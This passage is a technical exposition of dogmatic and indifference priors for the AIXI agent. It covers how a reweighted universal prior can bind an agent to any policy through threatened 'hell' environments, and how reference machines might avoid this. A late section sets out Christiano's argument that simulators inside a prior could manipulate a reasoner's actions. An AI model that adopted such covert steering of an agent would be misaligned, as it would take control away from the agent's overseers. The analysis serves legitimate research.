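An agent with a finite lifetime has no such later period. Suppose that the discount function gives no weight to anything after step m. Leike and Hutter show that for *any* policy π, computable or not, there is a universal mixture under which π(h) is the only optimal action after every consistent history of fewer than m steps. (They state the result for histories of up to m steps, but after m steps the agent has nothing left to earn, and all actions are equally good.)

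If the agent's lifetime is finite, π need not be computable, because the agent makes only finitely many decisions. A program can store the action π takes after each possible history in a table, and so compute π for the whole lifetime. With two possible rewards and a lifetime of 20 steps, the table has 2^20 − 1 entries, or 1,048,575. The rest of the proof is the same as before. We choose a threshold below every predicted value that can occur during the lifetime and build the dogmatic prior for that threshold.

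The prescribed policy can now be AIXI with some other prior, even though AIXI is not computable, or a policy that tries to earn as little reward as possible. Within a finite lifetime, any behaviour is therefore Bayes-optimal for some universal prior. Leike and Hutter then apply the imitation result to machine intelligence scores.

They also describe an *indifference prior*, which has the opposite effect. It is a single universal prior that makes every policy optimal for an agent with a finite lifetime of m steps. For two actions, 0 and 1, the reference machine treats the first m bits of its program as a mask and flips the agent's action at each step where the mask has a 1. With the mask 101, the actions 0, 1, 1 reach the rest of the program as 1, 1, 0. All masks are equally probable, so the rest of the program receives a uniformly random sequence of actions whatever the agent does. The agent's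 choices therefore don't affect its expected rewards, and its behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties. The machine has to be built for a particular m, and the policies are no longer all guaranteed to be optimal if the agent's lifetime grows but the machine stays the same.

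## How long the agent stays with the policy, and what this depends on

The theorem guarantees that the agent takes the policy's prescribed action only after a history h for which the policy's predicted value, V(π, ξ, h), is above the threshold ε. A policy may start well and then go unrewarded for so long that its predicted value drops below ε. Leike and Hutter observe that a dogmatic prior can make the agent follow any computable policy that keeps its rewards from getting too close to zero, but they don't calculate how small ε must be for the agent to follow the policy forever. Bayes' rule gives a sufficient value in a few lines.

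### When the agent never leaves

Suppose that the true environment μ is deterministic and belongs to the class, and that π always keeps a value of at least c in it. The predicted value of π is an average over environments, weighted by the posterior, and none of the values is negative. The term for μ alone is therefore a lower bound on the whole average:

V(π, ξ, h) ≥ w(μ | h) V(π, μ, h) ≥ w(μ | h) c.

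By Bayes' rule, w(μ | h) = w(μ) μ(h) / ξ(h). A deterministic environment gives probability 1 to the history it produces, and ξ(h) is at most 1. The posterior weight of μ therefore never falls below its prior weight, and the predicted value of π never falls below w(μ)c. If ε is smaller than w(μ)c, the agent follows π forever.

If an environment has a weight of 2^(−100) and π always keeps a value of at least ½ in it, any ε below 2^(−101) is small enough. The same ε works in every deterministic environment that has a description of at most 100 bits and in which π keeps a value of at least ½, so ε can be chosen without knowing μ. With ε just under 2^(−101), the resulting prior divides the ordinary weights by 2/ε, which is a little over 2^102. Dividing by this large factor would add only about 102 to the bound on a predictor's errors.

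The relevant description may be much shorter than a description of the whole world, because the calculation uses only what μ does while the agent follows π. We can therefore replace μ with any environment that gives the same results under π. For example, an agent might sit in a corner of a world that takes a million bits to describe, always seeing the same thing and getting a reward of 0.5 at every step. An environment that always gives that observation and reward, whatever the agent does, might take only 20 bits to describe. Its weight of 2^(−20) allows any ε below 2^(−21). A dull policy is thus easier to enforce forever than one under which the agent sees a lot of the world.

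If μ is random, its posterior weight can fall below its prior weight, because a run of unlikely results can make other environments look better for a while. The ratio ξ(h)/μ(h) measures how much better they look. This ratio is never negative, starts at no more than 1, and has an expected value under μ that never rises at any step, so it is a supermartingale. By Ville's inequality, the probability that it ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior weight of μ therefore stays above δw(μ) forever, and any ε below δw(μ)c keeps the agent with π. With the same weight and value as before, an ε of 2^(−108) is enough for a probability of 99%.

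These bounds are sufficient but not necessary, and a much larger ε often works. As long as the agent follows π, the predicted value converges to the true value, which is at least c. If ε is smaller than c, the predicted value can therefore be at or below ε on only finitely many steps. The agent is most likely to deviate from π early on, before the mixture predicts π's value accurately.

An example with a slow start shows how large this early risk can be. Suppose π earns nothing for 50 steps and 1 at every step after that. Let the true environment have weight 2^(−30), let an environment that always pays 0 have weight 2^(−10), and ignore all others. Both fit the first 50 steps equally well. Just before the first reward, the agent gives the true environment a posterior weight of about one in a million, so it predicts a value of about one in a million for π, whose true value is now 1. With ε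 = 0.01, the theorem no longer guarantees that the agent stays with π. With ε = 10^(−7) it does, while the general bound would require an ε below about 6 × 10^(−10) at γ = 0.99.

### A bad predictor, a loop and a poor bandit arm

Leike and Hutter describe three simpler kinds of task in which a dogmatic prior makes AIXI fail. The agent doesn't know that its task is simple, and its prior still contains every hell environment.

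In a sequence prediction task, the agent guesses the next bit and gets a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Leike and Hutter's prescribed policy gets every third bit right. If the sequence consists only of 1s, for example, the policy could guess 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 and so on. It earns 1/3 on average, less than the 1/2 that an agent would earn by tossing a coin. Two of every three rewards are zero, but the value never comes close to zero if the agent is patient. It is lowest just after a correct guess, when it equals

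γ² / (1 + γ + γ²),

or 0.33 at γ = 0.99. A small enough ε therefore keeps the agent at this level forever, although the same universal prior used for pure prediction would make only finitely many errors on the sequence.

The next case is a Markov decision process, in which a dogmatic prior can trap AIXI in any loop with nonzero expected rewards. Suppose a loop of four states gives a reward of 0.2 once per round, and one different action would lead to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step. At γ = 0.99, the value of staying in the loop is never below 0.049, so an ε of 0.01 is small enough once the mixture has learned how the loop works. Longer loops need a smaller ε. A loop that gives a reward of 1 every thousand steps has a value of only about 4 × 10^(−7) just after each reward, because the next one is so far away.

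The remaining case is a bandit, where the agent can get stuck on any arm that pays something. Suppose the prescribed arm pays 1 with probability 0.1 and another arm pays 1 with probability 0.9. If this bandit has weight 2^(−20), the bound for random environments guarantees with 99% probability that the agent stays forever, provided ε is below about 10^(−9). In practice ε can be far larger. Suppose ξ estimated the prescribed arm's success rate by Laplace's rule, as (k + 1)/(n + 2) after k rewards in n pulls. The estimate could fall to 0.01 only if the first 98 pulls all failed, or if an even less likely run of failures came later. The probability of this is about 1 in 30,000, so an agent with ε = 0.01 would almost certainly pull the poor arm forever. A universal mixture won't follow Laplace's rule exactly, but it also learns the success rate of an arm that the agent keeps pulling.

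### An agent that cares only about the next reward

Leike and Hutter mention an exception, a result in Hutter's 2005 book that AIXI succeeds at sequence prediction if it looks only one step ahead. Such an agent ignores later rewards, so the threat of losing them doesn't affect its choices.

In the earlier example, the policy guesses 1, 0, 0 on a sequence of 1s. With a one-step horizon, the value of a guess is the probability that it is right. As the agent follows the policy, it learns that its guesses of 0 get no reward, so the predicted value at those steps approaches zero. The predicted value of guessing 1 instead stays positive, because the true environment rewards that guess and has positive weight. Eventually guessing 1 has the higher predicted value, and the agent deviates. It receives a reward of 1, which rules out the hell environment because that environment gave this reward probability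 0.

The same reasoning limits the total number of errors for any universal prior and any deterministic sequence. Let w be the prior weight of the true environment, which always fits the history and rewards the correct guess. The agent picks the guess with the highest probability of reward, so among the environments that fit the history, those that reward its guess have a combined prior weight of at least w. (For random environments, we count each one's weight times the probability it assigned to the history.) If the guess is wrong, the combined weight of the environments that fit the history permanently falls by at least w. This total began at no more than 1, so the agent makes fewer than 1/w errors.

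This bound is much weaker than the one for a pure predictor. With a weight of 2^(−20), it allows about a million errors instead of 20, and a dogmatic prior with ε = 0.01 raises the limit to about 210 million. But the bound is finite, and it holds however strong the threat is. The argument fails for an agent that looks further ahead, because such an agent may choose a guess that will probably earn nothing now to avoid one that might lead to hell.

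The threat works even when the agent gives little weight to future rewards. At γ = 0.11, a reward one step away counts for 11% of an immediate one, but the policy's lowest value is 0.0108, which is above an ε of 0.01. At γ = 0.10, the lowest value is 0.0090, and the agent would deviate if the deviation's value under the ordinary part of its prior were more than 0.91.

Once the agent deviates of its own accord, this particular threat never affects its choices again, even if no reward arrives to refute it. The hell environment now predicts zero reward for every plan, so it lowers the value of all plans by the same factor. From then on, the agent ranks its options exactly as AIXI would with the original mixture.

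How far ahead an agent looks also matters in the simulated maze run in *AIXIjs*, where the agent stayed in its corner to avoid possible traps. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) defines the *effective horizon* as the number of steps after which only a chosen small fraction of the total discount weight remains. With a fraction of 5% and γ = 0.99, the value used in most of the AIXIjs runs, the effective horizon is 299 steps. The software typically plans only six steps ahead, because longer searches take too much computation.

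Because the planner looks only six steps ahead, the agent's belief in traps may not fully explain why it stayed put. The agent loses 1 point per step whether it walks or waits. If it saw no chance of reaching a reward dispenser within six steps, it had nothing to gain by moving, and even a tiny probability of a trap would have kept it in place. A fairer demonstration would repeat the run with a uniform prior and the same planner, with the dispenser close enough for the agent to plan a route to it.

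### How much weight the threat needs

With ε = 0.01, the special hell environment has a posterior weight of about 99%, but a much lower weight is often enough to keep the agent on the policy. Let q be the combined posterior weight of all environments that would give a reward of 0 forever after a deviation at the next step. The value in the other environments is at most 1, so the expected value of deviating is at most 1 − q. The agent therefore keeps any policy whose expected value is above 1 − q. For example, it keeps a policy with a predicted value of 0.9 if q is above 10%, and one with a predicted value of 0.3 if q is above 70%.

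Small changes to the weights therefore don't change the agent's actions. With ε = 0.01, the odds in favour of hell are 100 to 1 while the agent follows π. If π has a predicted value of 0.3, odds slightly above 7 to 3 would be enough to keep the agent following it. We could multiply the weight of every ordinary environment by 40 relative to hell, and the agent would still act the same way.

Small errors in hell's forecasts, however, accumulate, as they did for the fixed hells in Armstrong's example. If each step multiplied hell's odds by 0.999, they would fall from 100:1 to 7:3 in about 3,800 steps, after which the bound would no longer guarantee that the agent stays. The exact copying in the proof prevents this decay.

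### Classes of environments without traps

Changing the weights can make a hell more probable only if the class already contains one. Leike and Hutter write that any Bayesian mixture over environments that react to the agent is susceptible to dogmatic priors if we can choose the weights freely. They make an exception for ergodic Markov decision processes with a horizon that grows without limit, discussed earlier.

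The class of all finite Markov decision processes, including those with traps, offers no such protection. Given any process in the class and a policy that depends only on the current state, we can add a state that gives zero reward and has no exit, and send the agent there whenever it takes an action that the policy would not take. The result is another finite Markov decision process, so the class contains a punishing version of each of its members. A dogmatic prior is therefore possible even in a class smaller than AIXI's.

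The exception needs a growing horizon because a punishment can be very long without being eternal. For example, an agent in a pit might receive reward 0 and have a 1 in 10,000 chance of escaping at each step. An environment with such a pit can be ergodic, since the agent always gets out eventually. But at γ = 0.99, entering the pit is worth less than 0.01, even if the agent receives reward 1 at every step after it escapes. A prior that gives most of its weight to pits like this would deter the agent almost as well as one that uses hell.

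If an agent's effective horizon grows without limit, that horizon eventually becomes much longer than any such pit lasts. Suppose the reward at step t has the discount weight 1/(t(t + 1)). The weights from step t onward add up to 1/t, and 95% of that total falls within the next 19t steps, so the effective horizon for a fraction of 5% is 19t steps. At age 100,000 the agent looks 1.9 million steps ahead, so a pit that lasts 10,000 steps on average does it relatively little harm.

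We can follow this effect in the earlier choice between A, which always pays 0.3, and an untested B, which pays either 0.9 or nothing. Suppose that the agent can return to A after a failed test and gives B a 0.1% chance of being good. With geometric discounting at γ = 0.99 it never tests B, because the chance would have to exceed 0.5%. With the weights 1/(t(t + 1)), testing B at step t instead of never adds

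0.0006/t − 0.2997/(t(t + 1))

to the agent's discounted reward. The first term is the chance of success times the later gain, and the second is the chance of failure times the cost of one lost step. The sum is negative at first, becomes positive at about step 500 and is highest near step 1,000. The agent therefore uses A for about a thousand steps and then tests B.

The class also affects exploration when the prior is not dogmatic. Aslanides and colleagues ran a Bayesian agent with uniform priors in a 10-by-10 maze, where one dispenser gave 100 points with probability 0.75. In one version, the agent knew the layout and that there was only one dispenser, but not where it was. Once it found the dispenser, it had nothing left to learn and stayed there. In another version, the agent had separate beliefs about each square, so it learned nothing about the other squares from finding a dispenser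 in one. This agent sometimes left the dispenser to look for a better one and, averaged over 50 runs, explored considerably more of the maze. Both agents had largely stopped exploring by about step 150. The experiments contained no threat of hell, so they don't test the theorem, but they show that weights alone do not determine how much an agent explores.

### The lowest reward and the missing probability

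Hell deters the agent because 0 is the lowest possible reward. The specific value of the lowest reward would not normally matter, since adding a constant to every reward leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. It does matter for AIXI because the probabilities in some of its environments add up to less than 1.

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies, since an agent that receives no further observation can take no further action. They prove that replacing the missing probability with a transition to a permanent state with reward 0 leaves the value of every policy unchanged. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, an environment that stops is therefore as bad for the agent as hell, where the reward is always 0.

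The value of death stays at 0 even if we shift all the other rewards, so shifting them from the range 0 to 1 to the range −1 to 0 changes death from the worst outcome to the best. Martin and colleagues show that if rewards are never negative, an agent that knows its true environment avoids any action that leads to certain death, as long as some other action has a positive value. If all rewards are negative, the agent chooses certain death whenever it can.

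The effect of this shift on a dogmatic prior depends on whether the predicted punishment for deviating is that the environment stops or that it keeps producing the lowest reward. Suppose the agent gives a posterior weight of 99% to the environment stopping after a deviation, and staying with the policy is worth 0.3. After we subtract 1 from every reward, staying is worth about −0.7, if we neglect the chance of death under the policy. Deviating is worth at least 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × (−1) = −0.01, so the agent deviates immediately. In Leike and Hutter's proof, the punishment is a hell that keeps producing rewards of 0. The shift lowers these rewards to −1 along with all the others, so hell is still the worst possible outcome and the proof still works.

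A threat of death can keep the agent on the policy as long as a threat of hell can, because the agent comes to doubt the danger only by taking risks and surviving. Martin and colleagues compare a risky environment with a safe version of it that has no missing probability. Each time the agent survives a step that carried a 10% risk, the weight of the risky version relative to the safe one falls by a factor of 0.9. After 50 such steps, that relative weight is about half a percent of its starting value. They prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying under the actions it takes approaches zero, even if the danger is real. But in their example, an agent that never jumps off a cliff keeps its belief that jumping might kill it.

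Missing probability can be read as death or as complete ignorance about what comes next. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) suggest the second reading in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, and say they know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to coincide with a real chance of death. Their agent values a policy as if the missing probability went to the worst possible continuation. Another option is to renormalise, scaling up the remaining probabilities until they add up to 1.

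In one of their examples, the better action depends on how the agent treats stopping. Action 1 always pays 1. Action 2 pays 2, but each time the agent takes it, the environment stops with probability 1/2 before paying. The discount weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Always taking action 1 is worth 1. If stopping means death, always taking action 2 is worth only 2/3, so the agent should take action 1. If stopping means ignorance, the worst continuation still pays 1 at every step, because the example allows no lower reward. Always taking action 2 is then worth 4/3, so it is the better choice. Renormalising removes the risk of stopping and raises the value of always taking action 2 to 2.

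Wyeth and Hutter prove that death and pessimistic ignorance give the same values when rewards are never negative and 0 is one of them, which is the usual setting for AIXI. The two differ when we shift the rewards. Under pessimistic ignorance, the value of the missing probability shifts with the lowest reward, so an environment that stops remains a threat. Renormalising would remove a threat that consists only of stopping. None of these treatments affects the hell in Leike and Hutter's construction, because after a deviation it has no missing probability and gives the lowest reward with certainty.

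## Whether natural reference machines avoid dogmatic priors

Leike and Hutter deliberately reweight an ordinary prior in their proof, so the reference machine that produces the result has the threat of hell built in. They call this machine and the one behind the indifference prior unnatural, and ask what other properties a reference machine should have. In *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009), Hutter had already called identifying natural machines the most important open problem in universal induction and probably the hardest. As a modest start, Hutter suggested listing favourable properties and showing that some machine has all of them.

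To avoid dogmatic priors, it would be enough to find a property that reasonable machines have and dogmatic ones lack, without finding the single best machine.

### Short compilers in both directions

One candidate for naturalness is closeness to some ordinary machine U. A compiler here is a program that simulates one machine on another, as in the invariance theorem. Hutter suggested in his 2005 book that the machine behind the prior should have a short compiler on U, and Leike and Hutter consider also requiring a short compiler for U on that machine. The hope is that these requirements would limit the bias that can be hidden in a machine by giving very short programs to complicated and unusual environments.

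A dogmatic machine can pass this test. Suppose it first reads seven bits. If all seven are 0, it runs the rest of the program on U. If they form any of the other 127 patterns, it also runs the rest on U, but it compares each of the agent's actions with the prescribed policy π and gives reward 0 forever after the first mismatch. With random bits as its program, this machine gives the threat of hell a weight of 127/128, so a deviation is worth at most 1/128. Yet it can run any program for U with seven zeros added to the front.

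Leike and Hutter give upper bounds on the lengths of the compilers for both their bad machines. In the table, K(U) is the length of the shortest program for U on U itself, m is the lifetime for which the indifference prior works, and O(1) is a constant.

| Prior | Extra bits to run the bad machine on U | Extra bits to run U on the bad machine |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference prior | K(U) + K(m) + O(1) | m |
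| Dogmatic prior | K(U) + K(π) + K(ε) + O(1) | ⌈log₂(1/ε)⌉ |

For a lifetime of 1,000 steps, the indifference machine needs up to 1,000 extra bits to run U's programs, so a limit of a few hundred extra bits might exclude it. The dogmatic machine needs 7 bits for ε = 0.01 and 20 bits for ε = 10^(−6), or one more if the proof gives the ordinary mixture a weight of ε/2. A limit of about 100 bits would even allow thresholds small enough to hold an agent forever in many environments.

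In the other direction, the compiler's length depends on the policy. If π always pulls the left lever, K(π) is only a few bits, and the compiler is little longer than K(U). A compiler between two ordinary programming languages can easily be longer. A strict limit on length does exclude most complicated dogmas, because there are fewer than 2^(L+1) compilers of at most L bits and therefore at most that many machines, but it does not exclude the simple ones.

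The test also needs a good machine to measure from. Measured from the dogmatic machine, the dogmatic machine itself has a compiler of length zero, and U is only slightly different. Leike and Hutter conclude that requiring short compilers still leaves the problem of choosing U.

### Machines that imitate one another

In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller tried to avoid having to choose a reference machine. That choice matters because two universal machines can give the same string very different probabilities. An ordinary machine gives a string s of a million coin tosses a probability of about 2^(−1,000,000). A rigged machine prints s if its program is the single bit 0, and if the program starts with a 1, it runs the rest on the ordinary machine. The rigged machine is also universal, but it gives s a probability above 1/2.

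The rigged machine can imitate the ordinary one with one extra bit, but the ordinary machine needs all million bits of s to imitate the rigged one. Müller proposed that unnatural machines are hard to imitate in general, and that a random walk could measure this difficulty.

The walk feeds a universal machine one bit at a time. Once a machine has read a bit, the way it handles the rest of its input defines a machine, possibly a different one. If both possible bits lead to universal machines, the walk chooses between them by a coin toss, and if only one does, it takes that one. The rigged machine becomes the ordinary one after reading a 1 and can only print s after reading a 0, so the walk always moves from it to the ordinary machine.

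If the walk settled into fixed long-run frequencies, called a *stationary distribution*, each machine's frequency would measure how natural that machine is. Averaging all the machines' priors, weighted by these frequencies, would give one prior that favours no particular machine.

Müller proved that the walk never settles. The proof builds a chain of universal machines M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on, where Mᵢ reads a block of i bits. If the block contains only zeros, Mᵢ turns into a fixed ordinary machine. After any other block, it turns into Mᵢ₊₁. The chance of leaving the chain is 1/2 at the first machine, 1/4 at the next and 1/8 at the one after that, so the chance of never leaving is

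1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 × 15/16 × … ≈ 0.289.

A walk that reaches M₁ therefore has at least a 28.9% chance of never returning to it. Every universal machine can lead to every other, so a walk that reaches any of them also has some chance of never returning, and the probability of finding the walk at any given machine shrinks to zero. Müller compares the chain to a computer virus because each machine mostly produces slightly altered copies of itself.

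Smaller families of machines can have a stationary distribution. In Müller's example, every machine in the family resets to one chosen machine whenever a chosen word appears in its input. If the word is two bits long, the chosen machine gets a probability of at least 1/4. But this brings back the free choice that the method was supposed to remove, because we could choose a rigged machine as the one to reset to.

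### Relabelling outputs and actions

Müller has another proof, which also suggests why the attempt fails. It uses computable rules that relabel strings one for one, such as swapping 0s and 1s. If machine C turns into machine D after reading some bit, then C with relabelled outputs turns into D with relabelled outputs after the same bit. Relabelling therefore leaves the network of machines unchanged, so a stationary distribution would have to give each string the same probability as its relabelled version. But some relabellings, applied repeatedly, turn a string into infinitely many others. All of these would need the same probability, and infinitely many equal positive numbers cannot add up to 1.

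If a smaller family of machines does have a stationary distribution, relabeling the outputs of every machine gives a second family with an equally good claim to be natural. Müller gives the example of a string that describes a box of gas. The string can list the particles' positions first or their velocities first, and a state that is simple in one format may be complex in the other. Müller argues that, because of this ambiguity, any attempt to remove the dependence on the machine must fail.

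This is a strong argument against a unique choice of machine, but it doesn't show that all machines are equally good for an agent. Rewards can't be relabeled freely, because swapping rewards of 0 and 1 turns a good outcome into a bad one.

The names of the actions, on the other hand, are mere labels, so we might ask for a prior that treats all actions alike. Such a prior can still be dogmatic. Suppose an ordinary mixture that treats the left and right levers alike has a weight of 1%, and two threats have 49.5% each. One threat sends the agent to hell unless it always pulls left, and the other does so unless it always pulls right. At the first step the threats balance, and the agent is indifferent between the levers. If it pulls left, the threat against pulling left now gives zero reward for every plan, so it no longer affects the agent's choices. The threat against pulling right still has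 49.5 times the weight of the ordinary mixture, so the agent keeps pulling left for as long as that looks even moderately rewarding. If it had started on the right, it would have stayed there for the same reason.

### Treating reward and punishment alike

A more direct answer to Leike and Hutter's question uses rewards. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) tested learning agents on environments generated from random programs. Rewards ranged from −100 to +100, and the first bit of each program determined whether the environment negated them. Every environment had an equally likely counterpart with opposite rewards, so an agent that acted at random scored zero on average.

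Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, turned this trick into a general property of machines. Their definition of the twin also covers environments whose behavior depends on the rewards they gave earlier. The twin flips the sign of every past reward, runs the original environment on the resulting history, and flips the sign of the reward it returns. A machine is symmetric if each environment has the same complexity as its twin. Alexander and Hutter prove that any machine can be made symmetric by starting each program with one of two keywords, which determine whether the rewards are flipped. On a symmetric machine, changing an agent so that it treats rewards as punishments and punishments as rewards exactly negates its average score, and an agent that ignores rewards has an average score of zero.

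*Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) adds that swapping rewards and punishments reverses the sign of every agent's score if and only if a seemingly weaker condition holds, namely that every agent whose actions would be unchanged by the swap scores zero.

For rewards between 0 and 1, the twin replaces each reward r by 1 − r. A symmetric prior can then threaten hell for a deviation only if it gives equal weight to an environment that promises reward 1 forever. This seems to cancel the threat, but it does so only in part. Let the prescribed policy always pull the left lever, so that the twin reacts to the same deviations. Let the threat and its twin have 49.5% each, and let a symmetric ordinary mixture have 1%. While the agent pulls left, all three predict the same rewards, so these weights never change. Pulling right is worth

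0.495 × 0 + 0.495 × 1 + 0.01 × (at most 1),

which is between 0.495 and 0.505. An agent that expects 0.3 from the left lever will now try the right one. An agent that expects 0.6 never will, even if the ordinary mixture predicts 0.9 for the right lever.

A slightly more elaborate threat restores nearly the full effect, though neither Legg and Veness nor Alexander and Hutter consider it. Suppose the threat applies only from the second step on, and only in an environment whose first reward is below 1/2. (If the ordinary mixture would give a higher first reward, this environment stops, as AIXI's class allows.) The twin gives heaven for a deviation, but its first reward is above 1/2. If the first reward is 0.2, the twin's probability drops to zero. The threat of hell and the ordinary mixture remain, with weights in the ratio 49.5 to 1, so hell has a posterior weight of 98% and a deviation is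 worth at most 0.02.

If the first reward had been 0.8, the twin would have survived instead, and the agent would have deviated immediately, hoping for heaven. Symmetry requires the weight of hell after one history to equal the weight of heaven after its mirror image, in which each reward r is replaced by 1 − r. Since the agent experiences only one of these histories, a threat and its twin are guaranteed to balance only when the history is its own mirror image, as it is before the first reward.

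Alexander and Hutter's method for making machines symmetric does not remove the problem either. Applying it to a machine that contains the elaborate threat produces a symmetric machine that contains both the threat and its twin. Their theorem concerns an agent's average score over all environments, measured from the start, and does not limit what the agent believes after its first reward.

### Small machines and ordinary languages

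In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Hutter proposed limiting the complexity of the reference machine, for example its number of states and symbols. They expected that switching between simple machines would make little difference for highly intelligent agents.

A limit on size leaves only finitely many machines. A plain Turing machine with 4 states and 6 symbols has a table of 24 entries, each with 49 possible values, so there are at most 49^24 (about 2^135) such machines. There are 2^200 ways to pull two levers 200 times. If each machine enforces one of these sequences, at most one sequence in 2^65 is enforced by a machine this small. As with short compilers, the limit excludes nearly all complicated dogmas but does not guarantee that the machine avoids "always pull left". Using this limit also assumes that states and symbols are the right measure of size, and other models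 of computation have different measures.

Legg and Veness write that a machine resembling Lisp, a language built around lists, would give more weight to environments with short descriptions in terms of lists, while one resembling Prolog would favour environments with logical rules. A complex machine could also imitate the structure of the real world, making each challenge about as probable as it is in reality. Such a machine would presumably give real dangers about the right weight, but somebody would have to know the world well enough to design it.

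Legg and Veness ran their tests on BF, a minimal language with eight symbols, plus an added instruction that writes a random symbol. The more capable agents mostly scored higher. The results stayed qualitatively the same with 2, 10 or 20 values per memory cell instead of 5, and when the program's reward and observation swapped places. Legg and Veness call this a single but encouraging data point in favour of simple machines, since BF was the first and only machine they tried. It is weak evidence that such machines avoid dogmatic priors, because none of the agents used the distribution of BF programs as its own prior. Even the agent that approximates AIXI used a separate prediction method. The tests therefore don't show how a Bayes-optimal agent would act with such a prior.

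Participants in the forum discussion of Leike and Hutter's result expected that an ordinary language such as C++ would avoid dogmatic priors if nobody added anything strange to it, but said they had no proof. A rough calculation partly supports their expectation.

### How much weight threats get without rigging

On any machine, adding a description of π and c bits of instructions for the punishment turns a program for an environment into a program for its punishing version. The punishing version therefore needs at most K(π) + c more bits than the original, so every universal prior gives it at least 2^(−(K(π) + c)) times the original's weight. If K(π) + c = 20, this lower bound is about one millionth of the original's weight.

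On a rigged machine, the punishing version is much shorter than this. On an ordinary machine, we might guess that it usually can't be made much shorter. The threat then has about a millionth of the weight of the ordinary environments, so it lowers the value of a deviation by at most about a millionth. If the ordinary environments give 0.9 for the right lever and 0.3 for the left, the agent switches to the right lever.

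Each policy has its own threat, but the total weight of these threats is limited. No valid program may be the beginning of another, so the numbers 2^(−K(π)) for all computable policies add up to at most 1. If the guess about program lengths is right, all threats of this form together have at most about 2^(−c) times the weight of the ordinary environments, or about one thousandth for c = 10. The limit also holds later in the agent's life, because the ratio of weights between a punishing version and its original stays the same until the first deviation. An unrigged machine is therefore unlikely to produce a prior that assigns 99% probability to hell.

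But a rare threat can still stop an agent from testing an action if the prospect of improvement is just as rare. Suppose the left lever always pays a, and the agent is almost certain that the right lever does the same. It gives a small probability g to the right lever leading to a reward of 1 forever, and a small probability q to it leading to hell. If the levers are equally good, the test costs nothing. The agent therefore tests the right lever only if

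g(1 − a) > q a.

Only the ratio of g to q matters, so the result is the same whether both are one in a hundred or one in a billion. A program that rewards a deviation is about as long as one that punishes it, since the two may differ only in whether they print 1 or 0. With g = q, the agent tests the right lever if a is below 1/2 and never tests it otherwise. The table shows what happens if one of the two programs is a few bits shorter.

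| Length of the program for hell, compared with the program for improvement | The agent tests if the left lever pays less than |
|---|---|
| 10 bits shorter | 0.001 |
| 3 bits shorter | 0.11 |
| Equal | 0.5 |
| 3 bits longer | 0.89 |
| 10 bits longer | 0.999 |

If *a* is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, a difference of ten bits is enough to turn an agent that tests the lever half the time into one that hardly ever does. In BF, which has about ten symbols, ten bits amount to three symbols. Two ordinary languages could easily differ by that much.

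A prior based on an ordinary programming language may well lead the agent to test the right lever. An environment in which that lever gives more reward needs no memory, while one with a permanent hell has to record that the agent once deviated. The record takes extra instructions, so the first environment probably has the shorter program. The agent also considers environments in which the right lever gives no reward but the left one still works afterwards, and a patient agent loses little by testing in those. This argument is only a heuristic, because nobody can compute the exact program lengths and a short program can turn out to describe a hell that nobody intended.

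### Threats from simulators

The calculation treats threats as accidents of program length that favor no particular policy. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2016 that some hypotheses in a universal prior might contain beings who prefer particular policies. A short program can describe a universe with simple laws in which intelligent life evolves. Its inhabitants might work out that a reasoner elsewhere uses a universal prior, and simulate that reasoner's observations to influence its predictions and actions. The program for their universe would then be one of the hypotheses that fit those observations.

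To explain an agent's observations, the ordinary hypothesis must specify both the laws of physics and where in the universe the observations come from. A universal prior doesn't favor a thinking machine on an inhabited planet over the inside of a star, so specifying the location takes many bits. Simulators who care only about important decision-makers have already narrowed down the location, so the hypothesis that they produce the observations could be shorter, even though it includes a second set of physical laws.

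Suppose the location takes 300 bits in the ordinary hypothesis. If the simulators' physics takes 150 bits and their choice of this agent takes another 100, the simulation hypothesis is 50 bits shorter and has about 10^15 times the weight. If their choice takes 200 bits, the ordinary hypothesis is favored by the same factor. There are no reliable estimates of these lengths, so the argument doesn't establish which case holds.

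Simulators would be a source of dogmatic priors for AIXI even if nobody rigged the reference machine. They could copy the ordinary world while the agent does what they want and send it to hell if it disobeys. A promised reward or expected intervention that never happens is evidence against their hypothesis, but the agent never tests a threat that takes effect only after disobedience if it always obeys. The simulators' purpose also keeps hells and heavens from cancelling out, because they could punish one action and reward its alternative, and both would push the agent toward the alternative.

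The argument works only if the simulators' universe is simple and produces intelligent life, and its inhabitants care about what happens in other universes and devote computing power to it. Running a trillion simulations instead of one does not multiply the weight of their hypothesis by a trillion, since the program still has to specify which simulation the agent is in. Different civilisations may also want different things, in which case their influences partly cancel unless they coordinate.

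An agent whose prior makes a simulation probable is right to take the simulation seriously only if the prior is reasonable. A universal prior ignores the fact, known to any real reasoner, that a physical machine somewhere in the world is doing the reasoning. The argument from simulations therefore gives a reason to doubt that ordinary languages are safe, but it does not show that they are dangerous.

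### Whether the choice of machine is subjective

Philosophers knew of the underlying problem long before AIXI. In 1955 Nelson Goodman defined "grue" to mean, roughly, green if observed before a certain date and blue otherwise. Every green emerald seen before that date fits "all emeralds are grue" as well as it fits "all emeralds are green". The green hypothesis looks simpler in English, but the grue hypothesis is shorter in a language that has "grue" rather than "green" as a basic word. A dogmatic machine likewise has a short expression for "as usual until the agent deviates, and hell afterwards".

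Defenders of Solomonoff's method answer two objections in ways that conflict. When critics call its prior subjective, the standard reply is that any two universal priors almost surely come to agree as data accumulate. When critics object that nobody can compute such a prior, defenders reply that computable approximations exist, but these approximations need not come to agree with each other.

The conflict follows from an argument that Hilary Putnam published in 1963. Given any computable predictor, we can construct a computable sequence whose next bit is always the one to which the predictor assigns the lower probability. The predictor never gives the correct next bit a probability above 1/2, so it gives the whole infinite sequence probability zero.

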